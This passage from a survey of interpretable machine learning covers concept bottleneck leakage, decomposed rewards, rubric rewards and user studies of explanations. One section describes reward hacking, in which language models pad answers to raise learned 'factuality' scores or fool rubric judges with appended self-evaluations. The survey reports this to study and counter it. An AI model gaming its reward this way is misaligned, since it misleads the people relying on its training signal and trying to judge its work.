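A small average error can be misleading. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, trained two GVFs in the game Minecraft to predict whether an agent could touch a wall. One used what the agent could see, while the other had only a constant input, so it could do little more than repeat whether the agent had just touched something. The second GVF was useless, but it looked better by a standard measure of learning error. Simulating the future, as Lin and colleagues did, is a stricter check, but it still averages over the states the agent visits. If the cart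 ran off the left end in one test state out of 1,000, a prediction that was always zero would have an average squared error of only 0.001.

### What the labels exposed

Cart Pole is symmetrical, so an agent should respond to a mirror image of a state with the mirror image of its action. Lin and colleagues took a state in which the cart was near the right end of the track and still moving right. The agent preferred to push left, and the main reason in the explanation was the cart's position near the edge. When they flipped the state, the cart was about to leave the track on the left, but the agent still preferred to push left, mainly because of the pole's angle.

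The wrong action is visible without labels, but the labels add a possible cause, which is that the agent gave too little importance to the left boundary. A contribution is a difference in predictions multiplied by a weight, so it may be small because the agent didn't predict that the cart would leave the track, or because it predicted this but gave it little weight. The first is a fault in the prediction network and the second is a fault in the combining network, so they need different remedies. A reader needs the predictions themselves to tell which fault occurred.

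In Tug of War, an agent with 17 features faced a large attack in the bottom lane from an opponent it hadn't trained against. It had enough money to defend the lane, but it bought only one building there and lost the base. The agent predicted that a larger purchase would protect the bottom lane, but the explanation showed that the damage it expected to do in the top lane outweighed this. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and they suggest training it against more varied opponents. For Cart Pole, they suggest more practice on the left side. They report no retraining in either case, so both diagnoses are plausible but untested.

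They also write that the agent was planning to save money for the top lane. This reading is sensible, but it goes beyond the labels, which show only that the agent expected its units to do more damage there. None of the 17 features concerns money.

With 131 features, the agent predicted negative numbers of surviving units. Anyone who knows the label can see these values are impossible, as with the positive velocity penalties in Lunar Lander. Lin and colleagues suggest preventing negative outputs, which would remove these values but wouldn't necessarily make the predictions accurate. The larger set also takes longer to read, and the charts for one decision are divided into 11 groups.

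### The case for features chosen by hand

Deep learning owes much of its success to networks that learn their own features, so Lin and colleagues expected objections to supplying features by hand. They reply that without meaningful features, an explanation has to be a picture drawn over low-level input, which people must then interpret. The bird study supports this point, since annotators who grouped heat maps in much the same way often gave the groups different names. Lin and colleagues also argue that many applications already have suitable features, or that experts and engineers could supply them with reasonable effort.

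Their experiments test this second argument only in favourable conditions. The simulators for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander already expose position, speed and angle, and the researchers designed Tug of War themselves. A robot with only a camera has no ready record of whether it has scratched a table, so someone would have to build a detector, which could make mistakes. The need for features is easier to meet because they are used only in training. A simulator can supply them, and the finished agent then makes its predictions from its ordinary input.

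Developers may not accept even that drawback. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) observe that most explanation techniques have drawbacks that the wider deep learning community has been unwilling to accept. They propose training a system to build a causal model of itself instead.

A poor set of features can make the agent worse, because situations with different prospects may have the same predictions. If fuel were the only feature in Lunar Lander, a crash and a safe landing that burned the same amount would look identical. Lin and colleagues didn't test a deliberately poor set, so it is unclear how quickly performance would fall. A set can also be good enough for winning but leave out something a reader needs, as the 17 features left out money. This problem is harder to notice because the agent can still score highly. Adding features indiscriminately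 doesn't solve it, as the 131-feature agent shows.

Even with a good set of features, the combining network is opaque. An ESP explanation identifies the expected consequences that separate two actions, and the agent does choose by them. But it doesn't explain why a consequence gets the weight it does, and the same change in velocity may count for an action in one state and against it in another. A weighted sum would be much easier to follow, because the same weights would apply in every state, and Bilodeau and colleagues' objection wouldn't apply to it. The designer would then need features that lead to good decisions when weighted and added, which in Tug of War might mean working out much of the strategy beforehand.

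### Other ways to describe an expected future

Later methods need different kinds of human input. Saulières describes one by Tsuchiya and colleagues (2023), in which the user names types of state in advance and extra networks estimate a Q-value for each. Yu and colleagues (2023) use the agent's experience to learn a causal model that links actions to state variables and outcomes. Earlier versions needed a person to specify those links. Such a model can show the steps by which firing an engine leads to a landing, whereas a GVF gives only the expected total.

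A GVF also combines how much of something will happen and when into one number, as with the "landing" value of 0.13. Towers and colleagues (2024) avoid this for rewards by having the agent predict each of the next several rewards separately. The same approach might work for named features, but readers would have many more numbers to read.

Yau and colleagues (2020) record which states an agent expects to visit. According to a NeurIPS review of their paper, they show that this information cannot be recovered from the Q-values alone, so the agent has to store it while it learns, which can take substantially more memory and computation. To explain an agent already in use this way, an engineer would have to retrain it or, as with CrystalBox, train a separate predictor.

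## When a labelled unit carries more than its label

In many classifiers with built-in concepts, training adjusts each labelled unit both to match its concept and to improve the final answer, whereas an ESP agent keeps reward errors from changing its labelled predictions. A unit trained both ways can match its label in nearly every test and still pass on information that the label doesn't mention.

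### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out the usual design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. People label each training example $x$ with the right answer $y$ and with a list of concepts $c$. A network $g$ predicts the concepts, and a second network $f$ computes the answer from those predictions alone, so that $\hat y=f(g(x))$.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The other was to identify the species in the bird photographs that the Oregon State team had used, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

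There are three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the human labels, and $f$ learns to compute the answer from the human labels. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the outputs of $g$. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),c_j\big)$$

The first term is the error in the answer, the second is the error in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

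| Training | Error in arthritis grade (0 to 3) | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays. It did on the birds, though joint training removed most of the increase. When Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place in training and another in the test, the ordinary network got 62.7% wrong and the jointly trained bottleneck got 48.2% wrong.

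The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value and $f$ recomputes the grade. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the dataset, so their simulated radiologist never made a mistake. Corrections worked best after independent training. In one joint model with λ at only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse, which is odd for a network meant to compute the grade from the concepts.

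### A species hidden in the second decimal place

Suppose two species of bird both have brown wings, and a unit labelled "wing colour: brown" outputs 0.61 for the first species and 0.64 for the second. A reader would take both values to mean "probably brown". But the next layer can multiply the output by 100 and subtract 62.5, which gives −1.5 for the first species and +1.5 for the second. These values convert to an 18% and an 82% chance that the bird is the second species. The explanation would cite brown wings as the reason for the choice, although both species have them.

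This is leakage, and joint training encourages it because a small increase in concept loss can greatly reduce the loss on the answer. Raising the first output from 0.61 to 0.64 would reduce the usual concept loss for that bird from 0.49 to 0.45. But the network could then only guess between the species, and its loss on the answer would rise from 0.20 to 0.69.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a person confirms that the wings are brown and sets the unit to 1, the next layer computes 37.5 and the network chooses the second species for both birds, which is wrong for the first.

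*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as the information that the outputs $\hat c$ give about the answer beyond what the yes-or-no concepts $c$ give:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the wings are brown leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. The unit's output leaves none, so it leaks one bit.

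### The first experiments

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) describe a simple test for extra information in a labelled unit in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained bottlenecks for the knee X-rays with only one concept each, and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. A unit that carried only its concept should do no better than the true value. The jointly trained units did much better, with errors from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true values. The best single unit came close to the joint model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42. Each unit had largely become a detector of arthritis, regardless of its label.

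Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps for the bird concepts, and the one for "leg colour" didn't highlight the leg. This is weaker evidence, since heat maps are unreliable, and the result may have another cause. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so a network can predict leg colour from any sign of the species, even when the leg isn't visible. The maps looked much the same after independent training, which fits that explanation.

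Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even with sequential training, where $g$ learns the concepts without seeing the answers. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about the answer. A second network that received only the two predicted probabilities scored 69%, rather than the 50% expected without leakage.

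This happens because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary of the concept. Some digits look more like a four than others do, so the "four" unit scores each image by its resemblance to a four, and that score happens to help distinguish odd from even. This is a by-product of using a continuous number for a yes-or-no concept, and nothing in the training of $g$ rewarded it.

The problem gets worse when the bottleneck has no unit for a concept the task depends on. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had units for only two. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two gave a score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two labelled units must also have carried information about the third concept.

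### Measures of leakage

Later work separates two kinds of leakage. A unit may tell more about the answer than its concept does, or more about another concept than its own concept does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four designs, with one training run each:

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
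| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers instead of one, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for other information, a criticism that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also makes. The energy-based design scores almost perfectly on leakage, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its units don't explain the answer. A leakage score therefore needs to be paired with a test of whether the answer depends on the units.

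The scores are also estimates. Researchers measure how much information a unit carries by training another classifier to extract it, and a weak classifier will miss some. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their measure was. They validated the measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage.

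### Hard concepts and independent training

The obvious remedy is to pass on only a yes or a no, called a hard concept. With a threshold of 0.5, both 0.61 and 0.64 become "yes", so the difference between them disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was still high with probabilities, but fell to about 50% with hard concepts, as it should.

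Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) measured the loss of accuracy on the bird photographs in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their hard model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no values according to the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting answers. A shift from 0.61 to 0.64 in one unit therefore moves the average by at most three percentage points. The first column of figures counts a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

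| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The second row is the most worrying because the network almost never got the whole list of concepts right, yet it still named the species in four photographs out of five. Using hard concepts lowered accuracy by about three points. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of that loss by predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones. An animal with fur, for example, is unlikely to have scales. By their rough timings, this model took about five times as long to train as the ones that use probabilities.

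In more recent tests, hard concepts reduced accuracy by less. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a loss of 0.3 points on the birds and of 0.8 and 1.3 points on two sets of everyday images. Park's own design keeps hard concepts and reached 72.4% on the birds, compared with 67.5% for the ordinary model with probabilities. It assumes that concepts come in typical combinations, called latent classes, so when a person corrects one concept, the model updates the others too. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to a dark class, in which 90% of birds have a black crown and 80% a black throat, or a pale class, in which the figures are 10% and 20%. The chance of a black throat is then 50%. If a person confirms the black crown, the dark class becomes nine times as likely as the pale one, and the chance of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

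Even hard concepts may let information beyond their labels through the bottleneck. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of hard concepts with no meaning could still capture a good deal about the images. Ten yes-or-no units have 1,024 possible combinations, more than enough to distinguish 200 species.

Independent training instead stops the leak at $f$, which learns only from human labels. Because $f$ is never trained on values like 0.61 and 0.64, it can't learn what the difference between them means. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) confirms that corrections are generally most effective under this scheme. But in the experiment by Koh and colleagues, independent training raised the species error rate from 19.9% to 24.0%.

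### Side channels and the case for some leakage

These losses in accuracy are for a full list of concepts, and they grow quickly when the list is short. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gave the bird networks only 22 concepts, and with independent training they identified just 47.6% of the birds. He argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that most real lists are incomplete, so a network that uses only the listed concepts will be too inaccurate for anyone to want it.

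A side channel is an open way around the bottleneck. The designer adds units without labels, and $f$ uses them together with the labelled ones. When Espinosa Zarlenga added 500 such units, accuracy rose to 73.3%. Koh and colleagues had worried that the unlabelled units would also carry the labelled concepts, in which case correcting "wing colour" might change nothing. This does happen if the network trains in the ordinary way. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents it with an extra term in the loss, which measures the error in the answer after the true values have replaced all the predicted concepts:

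$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The network then has to use corrected concepts, and correcting them improved its answers. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concept list lacks and stays separate from the part of the network that a correction changes.

He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the network with the side channel shared 4.31 of them with an independently trained network that had no side channel. Two independently trained networks shared 4.45, and without the extra loss the overlap was only 2.01. So the network seems to use its labelled concepts much as a network without a side channel does. But the comparison ignores the smaller weights, and 500 small contributions can easily outweigh five large ones.

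The 25.7-point gap in accuracy means that for at least a quarter of the photographs, the network with the side channel was right and the one limited to labelled concepts was wrong. The labelled concepts explain at most part of those correct answers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and replies that a network without leakage explains no more and is wrong more often. That is a fair argument for someone who mainly wants the right species, but someone who has to check the reasoning might still prefer the less accurate network, because its mistakes follow from concepts that a person can inspect.

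A side channel has the advantage that its size is measurable. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score, the information that the concepts give about the answer divided by the information that the concepts and the input give together:

$$\mathcal C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

A score of 1 means that the listed concepts contain all the information about the answer that is in the image. A low score is a sign that the list lacks something important. In the experiments, corrections still worked well with a side channel of 100 unlabelled units, except when the list had only one or two groups of concepts.

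### Bottlenecks labelled by other models

Labelling every training image for every concept by hand is expensive, so several designs use a vision-language model instead. Some use CLIP's score for how well the image matches the concept's name, and others ask a model whether the concept is present. A language model can also write the list of concepts, as in LAD.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) kept the human list of concepts and tested only the labelling. Measured against human labels, the best labels for the birds had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. For photographs of celebrities, with concepts such as hair colour and glasses, both figures were just under 0.7. For computer-drawn shapes, they were about 0.3, although the concepts were as simple as "red" or "sphere". Debole and colleagues suspect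 that the drawings were too unlike the photographs the labelling models had trained on.

Networks trained on poor labels could still give good answers, so a developer who looked only at the answers would have no reason to doubt the labels. One design, the label-free bottleneck, scored 0.96 out of 1 at recognising a particular red object among the shapes. Its units scored only 0.31 for matching the human concepts, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on human labels. On the celebrity data, it scored 0.99 at predicting the recorded gender and 0.41 for matching the concepts.

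To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues ranked the concepts from least to most relevant to the answer. They then trained simple classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with the human labels and once with the network's outputs. If the outputs predict the answer better than the labels do, the difference counts as leakage. On the celebrities, leakage was 0.41 for the network trained on human labels, 0.53 for the label-free one, and 0.92 and 0.99 for two others. On the birds, it was 0.10 with human labels and at most 0.02 with labels from models.

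The bird result doesn't show that those units are named accurately. The label-free network had one of the lowest leakage scores on the bird data, but it matched the human concepts poorly, scoring 0.25. The leakage score counts only information that the human labels don't contain, and the bird labels together nearly determine the species. A unit that detects tail shape under the name "wing colour" would be mislabelled, but it would add no information beyond the labels.

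A long list of concepts can hide the same fault. The original versions of these designs used up to 10,000 concepts and were more accurate on the birds than the same designs with the human list. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets more information through even if the concepts mean nothing. *AnyBottle* (2026) keeps the list short. It starts from a pool of learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, and repeatedly adds the feature that best explains the bottleneck's current mistakes. This needs no labelled images, but someone still has to label the features after training.

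### Rewards for being helpful

The same question arises when developers train language models. In Lunar Lander, the simulator records a crash, and the reward type "crash" refers to that event. Nothing records that an answer was helpful. Developers therefore ask people to rate answers and train a reward model, a network that predicts the ratings, to provide the reward. Some reward models predict a separate score for each of several named dimensions and combine them:

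$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $r_k$ is the score for one dimension and $w_k$ is its weight. The design resembles a concept bottleneck with ratings in place of concept labels. It has the same weakness, because a score can match the ratings by relying on features that its name doesn't describe.

The names also need definitions. On the scales in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), an answer gets 2 for verbosity if its length is average for the prompt and 4 if it is particularly long. A high score is therefore favourable for helpfulness but not for verbosity.

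Raters agree more on some labels than on others. *Poolwise* (2026) reports the reliability of a single rater, compared with the others, in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, as 0.63 for correctness, 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.44 for verbosity and 0.26 for coherence. The low figure for coherence may mean that people understand the word differently, or that most answers are about equally coherent, which leaves few differences for raters to agree on. Either way, a reward model trained on one person's coherence ratings would learn mostly noise.

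Noise lowers the correlation between two scores, which makes them look more distinct than they are. Suppose "helpful" and "coherent" meant the same thing to everyone, and one person rated each answer for helpfulness and another for coherence. If the helpfulness ratings had a reliability of 0.62 and the coherence ratings 0.26, the expected correlation between them would be √(0.62 × 0.26), or about 0.40. A low correlation between two named scores is therefore poor evidence that they measure different things.

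*Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) presents a reward model that scores agents operating phones and websites on five dimensions, including helpfulness and coherence. The paper treats the dimensions as independent because all the correlations between them are below 0.47. But two scores with a correlation of 0.47 share about 22% of their variation, so the dimensions could still overlap considerably. Removing helpfulness from the reward lowered performance on a set of phone tasks by 6.9%, while removing coherence lowered it by 0.8%, so the scores evidently aren't interchangeable. This doesn't show that the helpfulness score measures helpfulness, since removing any score that tracked success would have lowered performance as much.

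The text of an answer partly shows what people mean when they rate it as factual or helpful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the qualities people perceived in answers with features a program could measure. People perceived longer answers as more factual (an association of 0.09) and answers with lists and headings as more helpful (0.07). The association was only 0.01 between information density and perceived factuality, and also between relevance to the prompt and perceived helpfulness. In a second analysis, the association for relevance was higher, at 0.07, but length remained the strongest correlate of perceived factuality, at 0.16. These associations are small, and longer answers may really contain more facts. The program's measures of density and relevance could also be crude.

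Small associations matter more once training begins, because the language model learns whatever raises its score. If a "factuality" score rises a little with length, the model can raise it more easily by adding paragraphs than by checking facts. This is reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which training against a learned reward model helped up to a point. Further training made the answers worse, according to a second reward model that stood in for the truth.

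### Rubrics

A more specific kind of label is a rubric, a list of criteria that someone writes for a particular prompt. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

$$R=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for things to avoid. The clip keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

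A criterion such as "tells the reader to call an ambulance" is much clearer than "helpful", but adding up scores on clear criteria can still favour the worse answer. Suppose a rubric about chest pain gives that criterion a weight of 4 and gives six easier ones, such as "uses plain language", a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets the ambulance criterion and one easy criterion gets 5/10, while an answer that meets only the six easy ones gets 6/10. Training would then favour the more dangerous answer even if the judge scored every criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines an alternative that groups criteria and awards a group's points only if the answer meets all of them.

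The judge can also be wrong. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He and colleagues saw models fool the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues that separates such failures from the limits of the rubric itself. A better judge would catch an answer that only appears to mention the ambulance, but it wouldn't fix a rubric with no criterion for mentioning one.

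Most of the proposed remedies change the rubric. RubricArmor finds and repairs defects before training. MetaRubric revises the criteria during training in response to the model's answers, while trying to preserve the original rubric's intent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the criteria at every step, so that a fixed template is less likely to succeed. The rubric's own score can't show whether any of these remedies worked, because it also rises when a model exploits the rubric. Rubric Dropout therefore compares the training reward with a measure of quality that depends on neither the judge nor the criteria. With the standard recipe, this comparison showed that models exploit rubric rewards.

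## What labelled explanations do for their readers

A label can describe its feature exactly and still be useless to its reader. User studies test, among other things, whether an explanation is liked, and whether it helps people do a task, predict the model's behavior or find the model's faults. An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that results for trust, understanding and task performance often conflict.

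### Reward bars for people without AI training

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations based on reward types on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. In the study's simple strategy game, an agent must attack one of four objects each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damaging its own side. One group of participants saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions. A third saw the game with reward bars, which show how much reward the agent expects from each action, divided into six types such as "enemy fort destroyed". The fourth saw both maps and bars.

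Each participant predicted the agent's target in 14 decisions, each time before seeing the agent's choice and the explanation. They then described how the agent makes decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct points.

People who saw both maps and bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Maps alone or bars alone did not produce a significant improvement. Anderson and colleagues did find a significant difference (p = 0.012) when they pooled the two groups with bars and compared them with the two without, but one of the groups with bars also had maps.

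Some of the improvement may have come from people repeating information from the interface. One of the main points on the list was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen the bars. The tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score.

Predicting the agent's next move was a harder test, and no group was consistently best or improved with practice. In one case, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong. The agent's own health was important there, and the maps showed it more clearly. On three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some participants with both tried to take everything into account, while someone with neither could simply guess that the agent would attack the weakest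 enemy, which was right for one of these decisions. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Identifying an agent's priorities

Reward bars did better when people had to identify an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies, in which 127 people judged agents that drive on a highway and 159 judged agents that play Pac-Man. The agents had different priorities. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent preferred, or that it had no preference.

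Some participants saw situations that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS had picked because the agent's choice mattered a lot in them, and others saw a random sample. Within each group, some watched short videos and others saw still images with reward bars. The bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. Selecting situations with HIGHLIGHTS made a clear difference only in Pac-Man, among people who watched videos.

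The fast driver was hard to judge because two of its rewards were fairly close. People who saw the bars for important situations judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, and those who saw the bars for random situations did so 44% of the time. Without bars, the figures were 26% for important situations and 18% for random ones, no better than guessing among three answers.

The highway study is the stronger of the two, because the rewards the researchers set determined the correct answers. In the Pac-Man study, they inferred each agent's preferences from its actions and Q-values. The bars displayed the same Q-values, so people who saw them could nearly read off the correct answers. Septon and colleagues themselves suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well.

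The agents also learned with HRA, whose labelled values can be badly wrong about what the agent will receive. But a type with a larger reward still tends to get a longer bar, so readers can learn the right order of priorities even when the bars are inaccurate.

### Deciding with the help of named concepts

The largest recent test for classifiers is reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026). In one study, 363 people sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Some had help from a concept bottleneck model, which used six concepts such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right.

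| Help from the model | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the named concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts didn't improve accuracy significantly over seeing the answer alone in either study. For sparrows, only the groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, but that doesn't show that they did better than the group that saw only the answer. People with concepts did only slightly better than the 80% the model would have scored by itself.

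About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, just significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). But excluding the least active people from only one group makes that group look better. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so motivation probably isn't the whole explanation. They conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see, and people actively use them.

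The sparrow study tested the labels under unusually good conditions. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the correct values by hand.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial with experts, in which 12 doctors and trainees with experience in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. The model named clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could change the values it gave them. Participants were right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the model alone. But they all had the model and its concepts, so the study can't show how well they would have done without either.

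When the doctors changed concept values, the values generally stayed as accurate as before or became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Corrections had clearly helped in the X-ray tests by Koh and colleagues, where the simulated radiologist made no mistakes. Furby and colleagues suggest another reason the diagnoses didn't improve, which is that the model weights the concepts differently than people do. A doctor may therefore correct the concept that matters most medically with little effect on the diagnosis.

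Furby and colleagues also had 104 non-experts play blackjack with advice from a model. Naming the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The combined effect was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but each group had only 13 people. Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve their play any further. Bogani and colleagues point out that players had to set yes-or-no facts on a sliding scale, which may have confused them.

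### Seagulls, cancer cells and explanations without words

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports an encouraging result with x-features, but it didn't involve labels. Non-experts learning to tell five similar kinds of seagull apart were 56% accurate without explanations and 72% accurate when they saw heat maps of the x-features. The Oregon State team describes this gain of 16 percentage points as a 28% improvement, which is relative to the starting level.

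The same approach did not improve people's performance on four categories of breast cancer cells. After a short learning period, people without training in molecular biology did almost as well as the network, so there was little left for explanations to improve. The team concludes that explanations can improve people's performance only on tasks that people find hard.

The seagull study shows that pictures of learned features can teach people where to look. It doesn't show whether names such as "wing tip" would have added anything, or whether people understood the network any better. A good field guide might have raised their accuracy just as much.

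The team later tested people's understanding of the network itself by asking them to predict its response to partly covered images. The explanations were structured attention graphs, diagrams that show several combinations of image regions that are each enough for the network's answer, and how its confidence changes when a region is missing. The graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, while ordinary heat maps made no significant difference. This result, from explanations made of pictures, is much stronger evidence of improved prediction than any of the studies of reward bars or named concepts provides.

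The five medical experts in *Explanations that Transfer* used verbal descriptions to predict accurately when individual features would fire. But predicting a model's decision also requires knowing how the model combines its features, which a list of labels doesn't include.

### Finding faults

Researchers have used labelled values to find several faults in agents, such as the imaginary gold that kept an HRA agent waiting. But these researchers had built the systems and knew what the values should look like. The study by Anderson and colleagues gives some evidence about ordinary readers.

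In one study, the agent predicted penalties for damaging its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. This happened because it was trained with SARSA, a rule whose predictions still included the random moves the agent had made while learning. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", all of whom had seen the reward bars.

If the bars made no difference and half the participants had them, the chance of all eight coming from that half would be 1 in 256. The result isn't surprising, however, because the agent never appeared to attack its own side when it had another choice, so people who saw only its behaviour had little reason to suspect a fault. The labels exposed the fault, but only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars mentioned it. More might have mentioned it if the researchers had asked them to look for faults.

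Bogani and colleagues measured something similar for single decisions. When the model misjudged an email, people who could see its concepts but not change them gave the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. In the sparrow study, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. They were clearly responding to errors, but they left most of the wrong concepts unchanged even though the evidence was visible in the photograph.

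People can also see a fault where there is none. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) tested how people judge a classifier from sample images that represent its concepts. For a picture of someone walking on railway tracks, the samples might show people doing various things on the tracks, which suggests the general concept "being on tracks". Participants rated such samples as low as those that all showed a wrong action, such as standing, and preferred samples that showed the same action as the picture. *When more precision is worse* (2026) notes that the action could matter when judging danger, so their preference may have been partly reasonable. Still, a person who reviews features this way might reject one that has learned a useful generalisation.

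### Does a name create unearned confidence?

A good label makes a feature easier to understand, but a fluent label might also make people think they understand more than they do. The studies of reward bars and concept bottlenecks didn't test this directly, because none gave some participants a correct label and others a wrong one for the same quantity. The best experimental evidence comes from psychology.

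Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, told 160 people about someone who behaved oddly, such as by taking a painting from the office after a colleague jokingly suggested it. Half read that he had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read the same explanation with an invented name for the tendency, "Depathapy". The name added no information, but it raised the average rating of how satisfying the explanation was from 3.40 to 4.40 out of 7.

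People who read the name were also more likely to think that everyone with the tendency shared a common cause, and that others with it would behave the same way. Feature names could be particularly harmful if they have the same effect. A feature labelled "eye" may respond to eyes, wing edges and bits of background, but readers who see the label would be more likely to assume that it detects one thing and will keep doing so in new images.

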